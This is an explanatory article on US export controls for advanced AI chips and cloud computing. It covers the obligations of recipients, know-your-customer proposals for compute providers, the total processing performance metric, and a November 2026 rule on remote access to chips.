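# Recipient obligations in AI chip exports and cloud computing

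## Who owes what when AI chips and computing power cross borders

Recipient obligations are duties attached to exports of advanced AI chips that fall on whoever receives the chips or the computing power they produce. Export controls have traditionally applied to the seller, who needs a government's permission to send a sensitive item abroad. The United States, home to the companies that design most of the leading AI chips, now also makes demands of recipients. Data centre operators may have to find out who their customers are, buyers may have to certify what they will do with the chips, and both may have to send reports to American officials or let inspectors in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

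One claim is that recipients of AI chips and computing power comply more with the rules, and see them as more legitimate, when they help make or enforce them. Legitimacy here means the belief that the rule-maker is entitled to impose the rule, and an operator can easily comply without believing this. The claim is plausible, but assessing it requires knowing who the recipients are, what each of them already owes, and what their role in making or enforcing the rules would be.

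### One server, from design to rental

Suppose a company designs an AI chip, a foundry in Taiwan manufactures it, and a Taiwanese firm builds eight of the chips into a server. A distributor in Singapore sells the server to a data centre in Malaysia, which rents it out over the internet to a software company in another country.

At the design stage, most of the burden falls on the factory, while the designer's obligation in practice is to give a truthful account of itself. Chip designers rarely own a factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which makes the circuits, and then to a packaging company, which assembles and tests the finished chips. American officials worry about designers with ties to China that have their chips made elsewhere. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires a foundry or packager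 that wants to export an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a controlled data centre chip. If the designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status, the foundry has to overcome that presumption. BIS has since closed off some of the ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

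US export controls still apply when a controlled chip is built into a server, because computers containing such chips have their own entry on the US control list. A Taiwanese manufacturer may still be unsure whether a given part falls under American law. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* includes a model certificate that a supplier can use to tell the next firm in the supply chain that a part may be subject to that law. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not consider it sufficient due diligence on its own.

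A distributor mostly has to ask questions about its customers. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an industry guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reproduces several of the "red flags" that BIS published in May 2025. They include a delivery address that nobody can establish, a customer that won't disclose where its parent company has its headquarters, and a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it is buying. A buyer that can't run the servers probably plans to send them on. The questions matter because General Prohibition 10, a clause of the EAR, forbids anyone to sell, transport, finance, store, use or otherwise service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it.

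When the server reaches Malaysia, the data centre operator becomes both a recipient and a supplier. As a recipient, it is often the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad named in the shipping papers as final recipient. Morgan Lewis advises that US controls can apply to the chip throughout the operator's possession of it, from import through use and storage to disposal. As a supplier, the operator sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning computing power over a network. It asks its customers much the same questions that the distributor asked it, and if a customer lies, the operator can end up giving false assurances to companies further up the chain. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China combines the two roles in a single licence condition, which requires the ultimate consignee to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised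 parties from using the chips remotely.

Under the EAR, an export is broadly a shipment or transmission of an item, or a release of technology. A cloud customer who rents time on a processor in Malaysia is not shipped anything, so its duties mostly reach it indirectly, through its contract with the operator. It must disclose its identity, its owners and the location of its headquarters, and accept refusal if its answers disqualify it.

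### How American law reaches a foreign recipient

US jurisdiction attaches to the item, so it can apply even though most of the firms in this chain are outside the United States and the server may never have been there. BIS treats an item as "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, is of US origin (wherever it is now), or is foreign-made and contains more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is usually 25% by value, but it is 10% for a few embargoed destinations, and for some items any amount is enough.

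The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made abroad, such as those from Taiwan, that might otherwise fall outside them. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a listed class of advanced chips or computers. It must also be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. Since leading-edge factories all depend on American tools, few if any AI chips of interest fall outside the rule. It applies to every destination worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope when it revised its chip controls in November 2026.

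Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that anyone needs a licence, which is BIS's specific authorisation for a transaction. That depends on the class of item, the destination, the user and the use. The strictest treatment goes to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. What matters most for recipients is that three kinds of event can trigger the requirement:

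- An **export** sends the item out of the United States.
- A **reexport** sends it from one foreign country to another, as when the Singapore distributor ships to Malaysia.
- An **in-country transfer** puts the item to a new use, or into the hands of a new user, without its leaving the country it is in.

The last of these, a transfer, does not require the item to move. A server can be transferred while staying in the same rack, and whoever has the server then needs the licence.

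Many of the duties also depend on what a person knew. BIS defines "knowledge" to include certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and infers such awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A distributor therefore cannot avoid liability by choosing not to ask. The law firm Morgan Lewis points to a July 2025 settlement, the first of its kind, in which an exporter paid a $140 million corporate penalty for violations based on "reason to know". The firm concludes that a customer's own certificate is still necessary but will not outweigh other signs that something is wrong.

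The Entity List is a public list of foreign companies and other parties that the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Supplying them with the items specified in their listing requires a licence. Morgan Lewis describes this as strict liability, meaning that an exporter who deals with a listed party without a licence breaks the rule, knowingly or not. Checking a name against the list is easier than checking ownership. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, then suspended that change. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not covered merely because of who owns it, though other controls, such as those based on where a parent company has its headquarters,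 may still apply.

### Measuring computing power

The control list needs some way to tell an AI chip from the processor in a laptop. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that rewrote the list entry for AI chips, introduced total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. By industry convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. A chip that can do 500 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000, close to that of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.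 On 8-bit numbers the same chip might run twice as fast, which again gives 16,000. Weighting by bit length therefore keeps a chip's score from depending on which precision its maker advertises. Where the results do differ, the highest one counts. The 2023 rule set the main threshold at 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance relative to their area.

TPP values can also be added together. The licence application instructions, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, told applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in each item, which gives 128,000 for the eight-chip server in the example. Officials can set limits in the same unit for a whole data centre or country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set country limits, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and formally rescinded it through BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*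 (2026).

Total processing performance (TPP) is a peak figure for hardware. It is as good a measure as any of what the servers in a data center could do, but it gives no information about who is using them.

### Why suppliers turn to recipients

The supplying state can examine the licence application, the exporter's files and the shipment before delivery, but it has few ways to check who uses the chips afterwards. A new tenant can log in to the Malaysian data centre from anywhere, without any hardware crossing a border. A chip could in principle report its location, but that would not show whether the tenant was allowed to use it. The operator holds the accounts and payment records, so the supplier has to ask the operator who the tenants are. For this reason, under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an operator whose customers change may need a licence long after the original sale.

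The operator may know the name on an account but not who is behind it. Morgan Lewis described the industry's complaint that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and that many of the judgments they have to make about customers will be wrong.

The EAR also provide for American officials to make checks abroad, both before a licence is granted and after a shipment. But BIS undertakes to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible", and the host government can block a check by refusing to admit the inspectors. The checks therefore depend on the cooperation of both the foreign state and foreign firms.

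"The recipient" can accordingly mean any of three parties, and their positions differ a good deal:

- The **operator** has the chips and most of the legal duties, along with a commercial reason to keep its supplier content.
- The **cloud customer** has the use of the chips and the best knowledge of what it is doing with them. It seldom has any say in the rules.
- The **host state** has the territory, the courts and the power to admit or refuse inspectors. It is usually under no duty in US law, but it may face pressure. In the November 2026 rule BIS lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

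A single duty can be shared with one party and imposed on another. Suppose the US and a host government negotiate a customer identification scheme, which the host government then enacts. The host government shares the duty, but a local operator that neither government consulted has had it imposed, and its own government's role in the negotiations may make little difference to it. The reverse can happen when a large operator negotiates the conditions of its licence and the host government learns of them afterwards. Evidence that sharing a duty with one party improves compliance may not apply to the others.

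### Four questions about any obligation

An obligation is supplier-imposed if the supplying state alone writes and enforces it. It is shared if the recipient helped to write it or enforces it under its own law, and if the supplier provides information or makes matching commitments in return. Many arrangements fall between the two, and four questions help to place them.

1. **Who wrote it?** The November 2026 rule is an easy case. According to BIS (2026), the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so even the agency that issued it was working to others' orders. Recipients may send comments for 60 days, but the rule took effect on the day of publication. An invitation to comment on a rule already in force is some way short of authorship.

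2. **Whose law enforces it?** A Malaysian operator might face a fine under Malaysian law, or it might face American penalties and the loss of its chip supply. It can also face both. The EAR state that compliance with foreign law does not excuse a breach of US law, and the other way round, so a host state that passes its own statute adds a layer without removing the American one unless the United States agrees to stand back.

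3. **Does information flow both ways?** Customer names and usage records go up to the supplier readily enough. What might come down is a warning about a particular front company, or the reason for a refused licence.

4. **What does the supplier owe or give in return?** The tempting answer is "the chips", which would make every export a fair exchange. A better test is whether the supplier has bound itself to something, such as a quicker licence, an assured quantity, or the same duty for its own cloud companies. A promise not to punish is a poor candidate.

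These features can stay the same when the wording changes. A government can rename a condition a "partnership" without changing who wrote it, who enforces it or what it requires. Contracts are a subtler case. Morgan Lewis observe that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in writing that US export controls apply to them, and suggest a neutral clause in which each party agrees to share the accurate information that the other needs to comply with any laws that might apply to it. Removing the reference to American law doesn't change the answer to the second question, since BIS can still penalise the exporter. But both parties promise to share information, and if the exporter keeps its promise, the answer to the third question has changed.

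## Customer identification by cloud providers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require a cloud provider to identify its customers and their owners, verify the information they provide, keep records, and refuse or report some customers. The proposals borrow heavily from banking, where similar rules have applied for decades.

The United States came closest to a general duty of this kind with BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American cloud providers and the firms that resell their services. The rule seems never to have taken effect, but it describes in detail what a provider would have to do. A few months earlier, two AI policy researchers, Egan and Heim, had proposed a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Most of the arguments about KYC for computing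 power concern the differences between the two proposals.

### Deciding whom to check

Egan and Heim proposed checking only the very largest customers. Their threshold is the total number of arithmetic operations that a customer's rented chips perform, and they proposed setting it near the amount needed to train the largest models of 2023. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total without seeing the customer's code or data.

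The chip used as an example for total processing performance can do at most 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which aims for a worldwide way to halt very large training runs, gives 10^25 operations as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. A customer would reach that figure after about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under twelve days with 10,000 chips running at their peak rate. Real training runs fall well short of that rate, so they would take longer.

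Egan and Heim suggest warning levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold (1.4 million and 2.2 million chip-hours in this example). At 100%, the provider would cut off any customer that had not passed the checks. They expect few borderline cases, because customers buying this much usually have to negotiate with a sales team, and because they think most customers will fall far below the threshold or well above it. They concede that the count is rough, since developers also do trial runs, which may bring the total to two to four times what the final training run uses. The proposal also leaves out customers who rent chips to run a finished model.

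A customer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its order among accounts or providers. A single provider can look for accounts that belong to the same customer, but separate providers would have to share customer information, which American antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Splitting also has a technical drawback, since large training runs work best on one tightly connected cluster.

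BIS's proposal would have required identification for every foreign account, including free trials, with no minimum size. A student abroad with a trial account would have had to prove their identity, as would a laboratory renting 10,000 chips. Much of the opposition to the proposal stems from the lack of a minimum.

### Identity, ownership and proof

Under the proposal, each provider would write its own "customer identification program". At a minimum, it would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer connects. The provider would collect these details from every customer to find out which ones were foreign, but would have to verify only the foreign customers' details. BIS left out national identification numbers because comments on a 2021 notice convinced it that checking them would be too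 burdensome. Egan and Heim would require much more information, but from far fewer customers: proof of incorporation, a list of directors, the owners' home addresses and government identification numbers, and an outline of what the computing power is for.

Both schemes look for the beneficial owner, the person behind the company on the account. BIS defined this as an individual who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises "substantial control" over it. Suppose five investors hold 20% each. None of them counts by shareholding, so everything depends on whether one of them has substantial control, and BIS was still asking the public what that phrase should mean. (The November 2026 rule on remote access turns on a different fact, the location of the headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent.)

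To verify the answers, a provider could use documents, other kinds of evidence, or both, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. Shell companies make this difficult because they can hide their owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it easier to find out who owned them. But the Treasury exempted American companies from the register in March 2025, so it now contains little information about shell companies set up in Delaware.

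BIS would have left the rating of customers' risk mostly to the provider, which knows its own services and customers. Egan and Heim wanted the government to define "high-risk" profiles and the provider to report any customer that matched one. Their suggested factors include a name on a sanctions list, unclear funding, a request for much more computing power than leading models typically need, and heavy data traffic to or from a country of concern. Another factor is having directors who are currently affiliated with a research institution in such a country, which would flag many people with ordinary academic careers.

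BIS wanted each programme to state when the provider would refuse an account to a customer it couldn't verify, when it would allow access under closer monitoring, and when it would close an existing account. The programme would also have to offer some remedy to legitimate customers who failed the checks. Providers would keep records of the evidence, the methods and any discrepancies for two years after the customer last used or closed the account. Once a year they would certify to BIS that the programme was up to date and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

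### Reports and resellers

The proposal separately required cloud providers to report any foreign customer's order that "could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have 15 days to tell BIS, counting from the transaction or from when they learned of it. BIS planned to publish the technical criteria for these models later. Executive Order 14110, which called for the reports, had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

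BIS gave examples of when a company must report. An American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits must report if it has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model. An American company that is training a model for a foreign client must report if it becomes clear partway through that the model will meet the criteria, even though the job wasn't reportable at the start.

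Privacy is a more serious problem here than at the identification stage. Egan and Heim argue that providers can run a KYC scheme using data they already have, such as chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are connected. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) think such data would probably also be enough to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. They accept that a provider can't verify finer details, such as what data the customer used for training, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

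BIS's report would have covered the customer's identity, the size and dates of the run, how the parties would protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and any incident in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code. A provider would have to get much of this from its customer, and a foreign developer might well hesitate to give the American government a list of its security failures. A report limited to identity, chip-hours and dates would avoid most of that difficulty, but not the conflict with foreign data protection law that several commenters had raised in 2021. BIS replied briefly that the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

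Resellers make customer identification harder because a foreign reseller rents computing power from an American provider and sells it on, so the provider may see one large account used by hundreds of people it hasn't identified. BIS would have made the provider answerable for the reseller. The provider could have dealt only with resellers that ran an identification programme to the same standard, and would have had to give BIS a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. It would have had 30 days to end the relationship if there was evidence that a reseller was not following its programme. Resellers would also have had to report large training runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports on.

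For the foreign reseller, this obligation is almost entirely supplier-imposed. American officials wrote the duty, and an American company would enforce it by cutting off the service. The company would have good reason to be strict, because a violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

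### How the American proposal stalled

The proposal grew out of two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers for an attack and moved to new ones before investigators could trace them. The order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, and allowed it to restrict accounts held by particular people or by customers in particular countries. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added the reports on AI training and the duties concerning resellers.

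This history explains why the proposal covered only American providers and excluded their foreign subsidiaries, as commenters had asked. The Malaysian data centre in the earlier example would also have been exempt, however many Nvidia chips it held, unless it was reselling an American company's service. The proposal would therefore have missed many of the chips that export controls target. It also gave providers 180 days before they had to apply a restriction on a named person or country, even though BIS complained of attackers who "quickly move to replacement infrastructure".

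One part of the proposal came close to a shared obligation. A provider that ran its own programme against abuse could be exempt from the identification duty if the Commerce Department approved the programme. The department would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and whether it had joined a consortium that pooled warning signs and helped smaller firms. The provider would thus have designed its own duty and received information in return. But the department could withdraw the exemption at any time, and the exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

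Comments closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the mandate for the training reports and the reseller duties. The revocation didn't affect the 2021 order, so BIS could still have finished the identification part. frtracker.app's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a third-party tracker of federal rules, showed no matching final rule in February 2026, but it has too little detail to prove much. BIS has since built customer checks into its chip controls instead, which is better evidence that the proposal has lapsed in practice, if not formally.

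The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, preserved in the AGORA database of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), included a warning sign for cloud providers. A provider helping to train a controlled model for a company from outside a list of favoured countries was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer that one was required.

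In May 2025 BIS issued guidance based on existing law, which included red flags for chip sellers and a policy statement on training AI models. Under the statement, a supplier may need a licence to provide advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American who assists with such training may also need a licence. The statement contained no procedure for identifying customers, but because the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly, it gave both the seller and the cloud provider a reason to ask who a model was for and how it would be used.

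During 2026, customer checks became a condition of having the chips, first through the KYC procedures that Chinese buyers must promise to follow and then through the November rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule controls advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. An operator can hardly comply without finding out who owns its large customers. The requirements now cover the Malaysian operator but, in most cases, not the student with the free trial.

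The 2026 rule is closer to what Egan and Heim proposed than the 2024 proposal was, though it departs from their advice in some ways. They wanted to require a licence for supplying large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, but the rule applies to a whole country's companies. They also argued against a blanket ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, because a provider can monitor a cloud customer and cut off its access, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. The rule's licence requirement could come close to such a ban if BIS grants few licences. They also called for "genuine co-design" with industry, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that took effect the day it was published.

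Heim and colleagues went further, setting out four roles for providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by denying access. They also wanted providers to identify domestic customers above the threshold, since a dangerous model might as easily come from an American company. None of the American measures described here does that.

### Objections to the 2024 proposal

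The most basic objection, from i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, was that the definition of an IaaS product was vague enough to cover almost any online service into which users type information. That is an exaggeration, because the definition requires that customers be able to run software of their choice. But the group had a point about the vague drafting, because BIS itself wrote that the definition would cover proxy services and domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and customers don't normally run their own software on either.

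The i2Coalition also found little evidence in the record that the rule would work. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, shared the government's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) also criticised the lack of public evidence and expected the measures to be ineffective. Some commenters had already told BIS in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. This seems right for small accounts, since a hacker who needs one cheap server for a week can use a stolen card and someone else's name. The argument is less persuasive for a customer who needs thousands of chips for a month, because that customer has to negotiate a contract worth tens of millions of dollars and keep up the pretence throughout.

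BIS estimated the annual cost to American companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The cost per customer is about 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, so the uncertainty lies mostly in the number of firms and customers. The low estimate assumes that 20 providers each open 100 relevant accounts a year, which is implausibly few for an industry that serves the whole world. The high estimate assumes 1,837 firms with 1,000 accounts each. That count includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although BIS thought most of them probably didn't sell cloud services.

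Neither estimate includes what foreign resellers would spend on their own programmes, a burden that BIS noted "would fall upon foreign entities". BIS also did not put a monetary value on the benefits, because it lacked data.

Commenters warned in 2021 that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive customers to clouds outside the United States, and ITIF feared a loss of trust in American providers. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported customer identification but wanted BIS to delay the AI training reporting requirement until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The risk of losing customers is greater for ordinary servers, which anyone can rent in Europe or Asia without American permission. Customers who need leading AI chips have fewer alternatives, because foreign clouds mostly depend on the same American-controlled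 hardware, and a duty attached to the chips also applies there. Those customers might still turn to Chinese chips, or other governments might resent the arrangement.

Few other governments had equivalent rules. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that China, the European Union and the United Kingdom were, like the United States, trying to impose new reporting requirements on AI firms and computing providers. The EU's AI Act uses a computing threshold, but the resulting duties fall on the model's developer. European rules on how cloud providers handle personal data, child abuse material and terrorist content do not require them to establish who owns a company that rents chips. The British government's 2023 policy paper on AI cautioned against unnecessary burdens on companies deploying AI. China comes closer to a general duty to identify customers. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required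 network operators to collect users' real identities for services such as internet access and domain registration. This lets the Chinese authorities trace users, but the law does not require operators to check beneficial ownership or the size of an order.

### What carries over from banking

In Egan and Heim's history of KYC in American banking, banks had reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972, but regulators did not enforce them and few banks complied. After Bank of Boston incurred a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people spread their money over several days or banks, a practice known as structuring. Congress eventually made structuring a crime in itself.

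Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate covers much more than identity checks. The 2024 federal budget allotted $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury agency that receives the banks' reports. At face value, the two U.S. figures mean that institutions spent nearly $180 on compliance for every dollar allotted to the agency.

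Neither the spending nor the number of reports shows how much money laundering banks detect. A bank that fears a penalty will file more reports whether or not it is finding more criminals. The events of 1985 are decent evidence that firms neglect a reporting duty until somebody enforces it, although they are a single episode without a comparison group. They don't show whether KYC helps banks find criminals.

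The lesson about enforcement probably applies to cloud providers too, since they have the same reason as banks to avoid costly checks on paying customers. The cost should matter much less for them, however. Banks screen enormous numbers of people, many of whom bring in little profit, while few customers buy very large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million. If a provider spent $100,000 investigating a customer of that size, the expense would be 0.2% of the bill. Because there are so few of these customers, government investigators could also make their own spot checks, as Egan and Heim suggest.

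Banks sometimes respond to KYC rules by closing the accounts of a whole class of customer, such as charities or money transfer firms, rather than judging each one, a practice known as de-risking. This makes sense for a bank when a customer earns it less than the checks cost, which would not be the case for a buyer of 10,000 chips. But fear of penalties could still lead a cloud provider to turn away every start-up with Chinese founders or investors. Small firms would be the most likely to suffer, because they are worth the least to the provider. The 2024 proposal's remedy for wrongly rejected customers would have mattered most to them.

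Customer identification is also more prone to conflicts of interest in a market with few buyers than in ordinary retail banking. A bank can usually lose one depositor without much harm, but a cloud provider may depend on a single AI developer for much of its revenue, or own part of that developer. Some developers run their own data centres and would be checking themselves. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover internal use, so that a company can't escape them by not counting itself as a customer.

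Banking KYC also relies on international institutions that cloud computing lacks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards, and member states enact them in their own law. Through the Egmont Group, 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information about suspected crime. States that fall short risk being publicly listed and having their banks treated more strictly. But a bank in a member state still answers to its own government under that country's law, and the government receives information as well as giving it. The 2024 proposal adopted the duties of banks without comparable international institutions, and would have made a foreign reseller answer to an American company and, through it, to BIS.

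## The November 2026 US rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could usually rent them in a third country, and nobody needed an American licence for the rental. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A tenant gets the results of a calculation, but the server stays where it is. BIS took a similar view of software. An American company could let foreigners run a program on its server if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

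Chinese companies rented AI chips on a large scale. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post, describes two deals for Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. INF Tech rented 2,300 of them through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 through Datasection, a Japanese provider. Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, drew the most attention in November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed had sold Chinese companies remote access to American AI chips.

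### Chinese subsidiaries could rent what they could not buy

Since November 2023, § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company takes delivery elsewhere. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies were unsure whether this older requirement still applied.

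BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that the requirement was still in force and covered the foreign subsidiaries of D:5 companies, as the legal alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains. A BIS spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023", as Tolomia (2026) reported in Quartz. If so, any company that had sold chips to such a subsidiary without a licence since then had probably broken the law. BIS drew attention to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

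The guidance was more lenient for operators. According to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, "bona fide" data centre operators that already had advanced chips and otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using and servicing those chips until further notice.

The guidance did not cover renting. For example, a distributor would need a licence to sell a server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, but the subsidiary could rent the same server from a Malaysian operator. BIS describes the November rule as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is accurate for this case.

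### What triggers the new licence requirement

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and added § 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are destined for a data centre that will provide a significant amount of computing power to certain customers. A customer is covered if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is roughly its effect, though legally the licence requirement still applies to the chips. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without entirely reversing BIS's position.

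Most covered customers that want this much computing power are probably Chinese, but the D:5 list includes many other countries. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the January 2025 rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 D:5 countries, including Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua. A Lebanese university's spin-off company would also be a covered customer.

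The rule calls the chips "advanced SI semiconductors". SI stands for "super intelligence", which, according to a footnote, Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, substitutes for "artificial intelligence". The new name does not narrow the set of chips that need a licence. Morrison Foerster identify the covered items as the AI chips and computers already on the control list, along with related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, is not covered.

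The control depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. Because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, a distributor would have trouble claiming it didn't know if it sold 1,000 chips to a data centre whose only announced tenant was Chinese. The control also covers indirect access, so it still applies when there is a reseller between the operator and the customer. Putting the chip inside a foreign product does not avoid the control either. The EAR normally exempt a foreign-made item with a small enough share of American content, but not if the supplier knows the item is going to a prohibited use.

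Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must also carry out what BIS calls "robust due diligence". They have to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns part of a customer or controls it, even through intermediaries. This duty is broader than the licence requirement. A Singapore company with an ultimate parent in Hangzhou is a covered customer. An independent Singapore company in which a Shenzhen fund holds 20% probably isn't covered, but the operator still has to find out about the fund.

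### How many chips reach the threshold

A "significant" amount of computing power means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips to which covered customers have access. Perkins Coie equate 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which gives 15,800 per chip. The H100 matches this closely. Its peak rate is about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 15,800 each, the number of H100s needed is:

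12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.5

So 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, are just enough to reach the threshold. Even if Blackwell chips were no more powerful than H100s, INF Tech's 2,300 would come to about three times the threshold and Tencent's 15,000 to nearly twenty times. Because the threshold is fixed, customers will reach it with fewer chips as chips improve. They would need only 380 chips with twice the TPP of an H100.

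An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across "linked data centers", because their TPP is counted together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The table shows how the threshold applies to H100s rented to covered customers.

| Arrangement | TPP available | Above the threshold? |
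|---|---|---|
| 700 chips for one customer at one site | 11,060,000 | No |
| 760 chips for one customer at one site | 12,008,000 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two linked sites | 12,640,000 | Yes |
| 400 chips at each of two unconnected sites | 6,320,000 per site | No |
| 400 chips for each of two unrelated customers at one site | 12,640,000 in total | Depends on how BIS counts customers |

The last row matters to any operator with several Chinese tenants. In introducing the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" with its headquarters in a covered country and in another to computing power for "companies". On the first reading, each customer would have its own allowance of 12,000,000, while on the second, all of them would share one. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how it aggregates computing power among the main issues industry should consider commenting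 on. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add up the computing power of all its covered customers.

TPP is a rate, so the threshold limits how much computing power customers can use at once, but apparently not how long they can use it. Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud providers would have counted total use. The two measures can rank customers differently. A company that rents 800 H100s for a day uses 19,200 chip-hours and exceeds BIS's threshold. One that rents 700 for a year stays below the threshold but uses more than 6 million chip-hours. At peak rate, its chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in that year, twice the figure that regulatory proposals often use for a very large training run.

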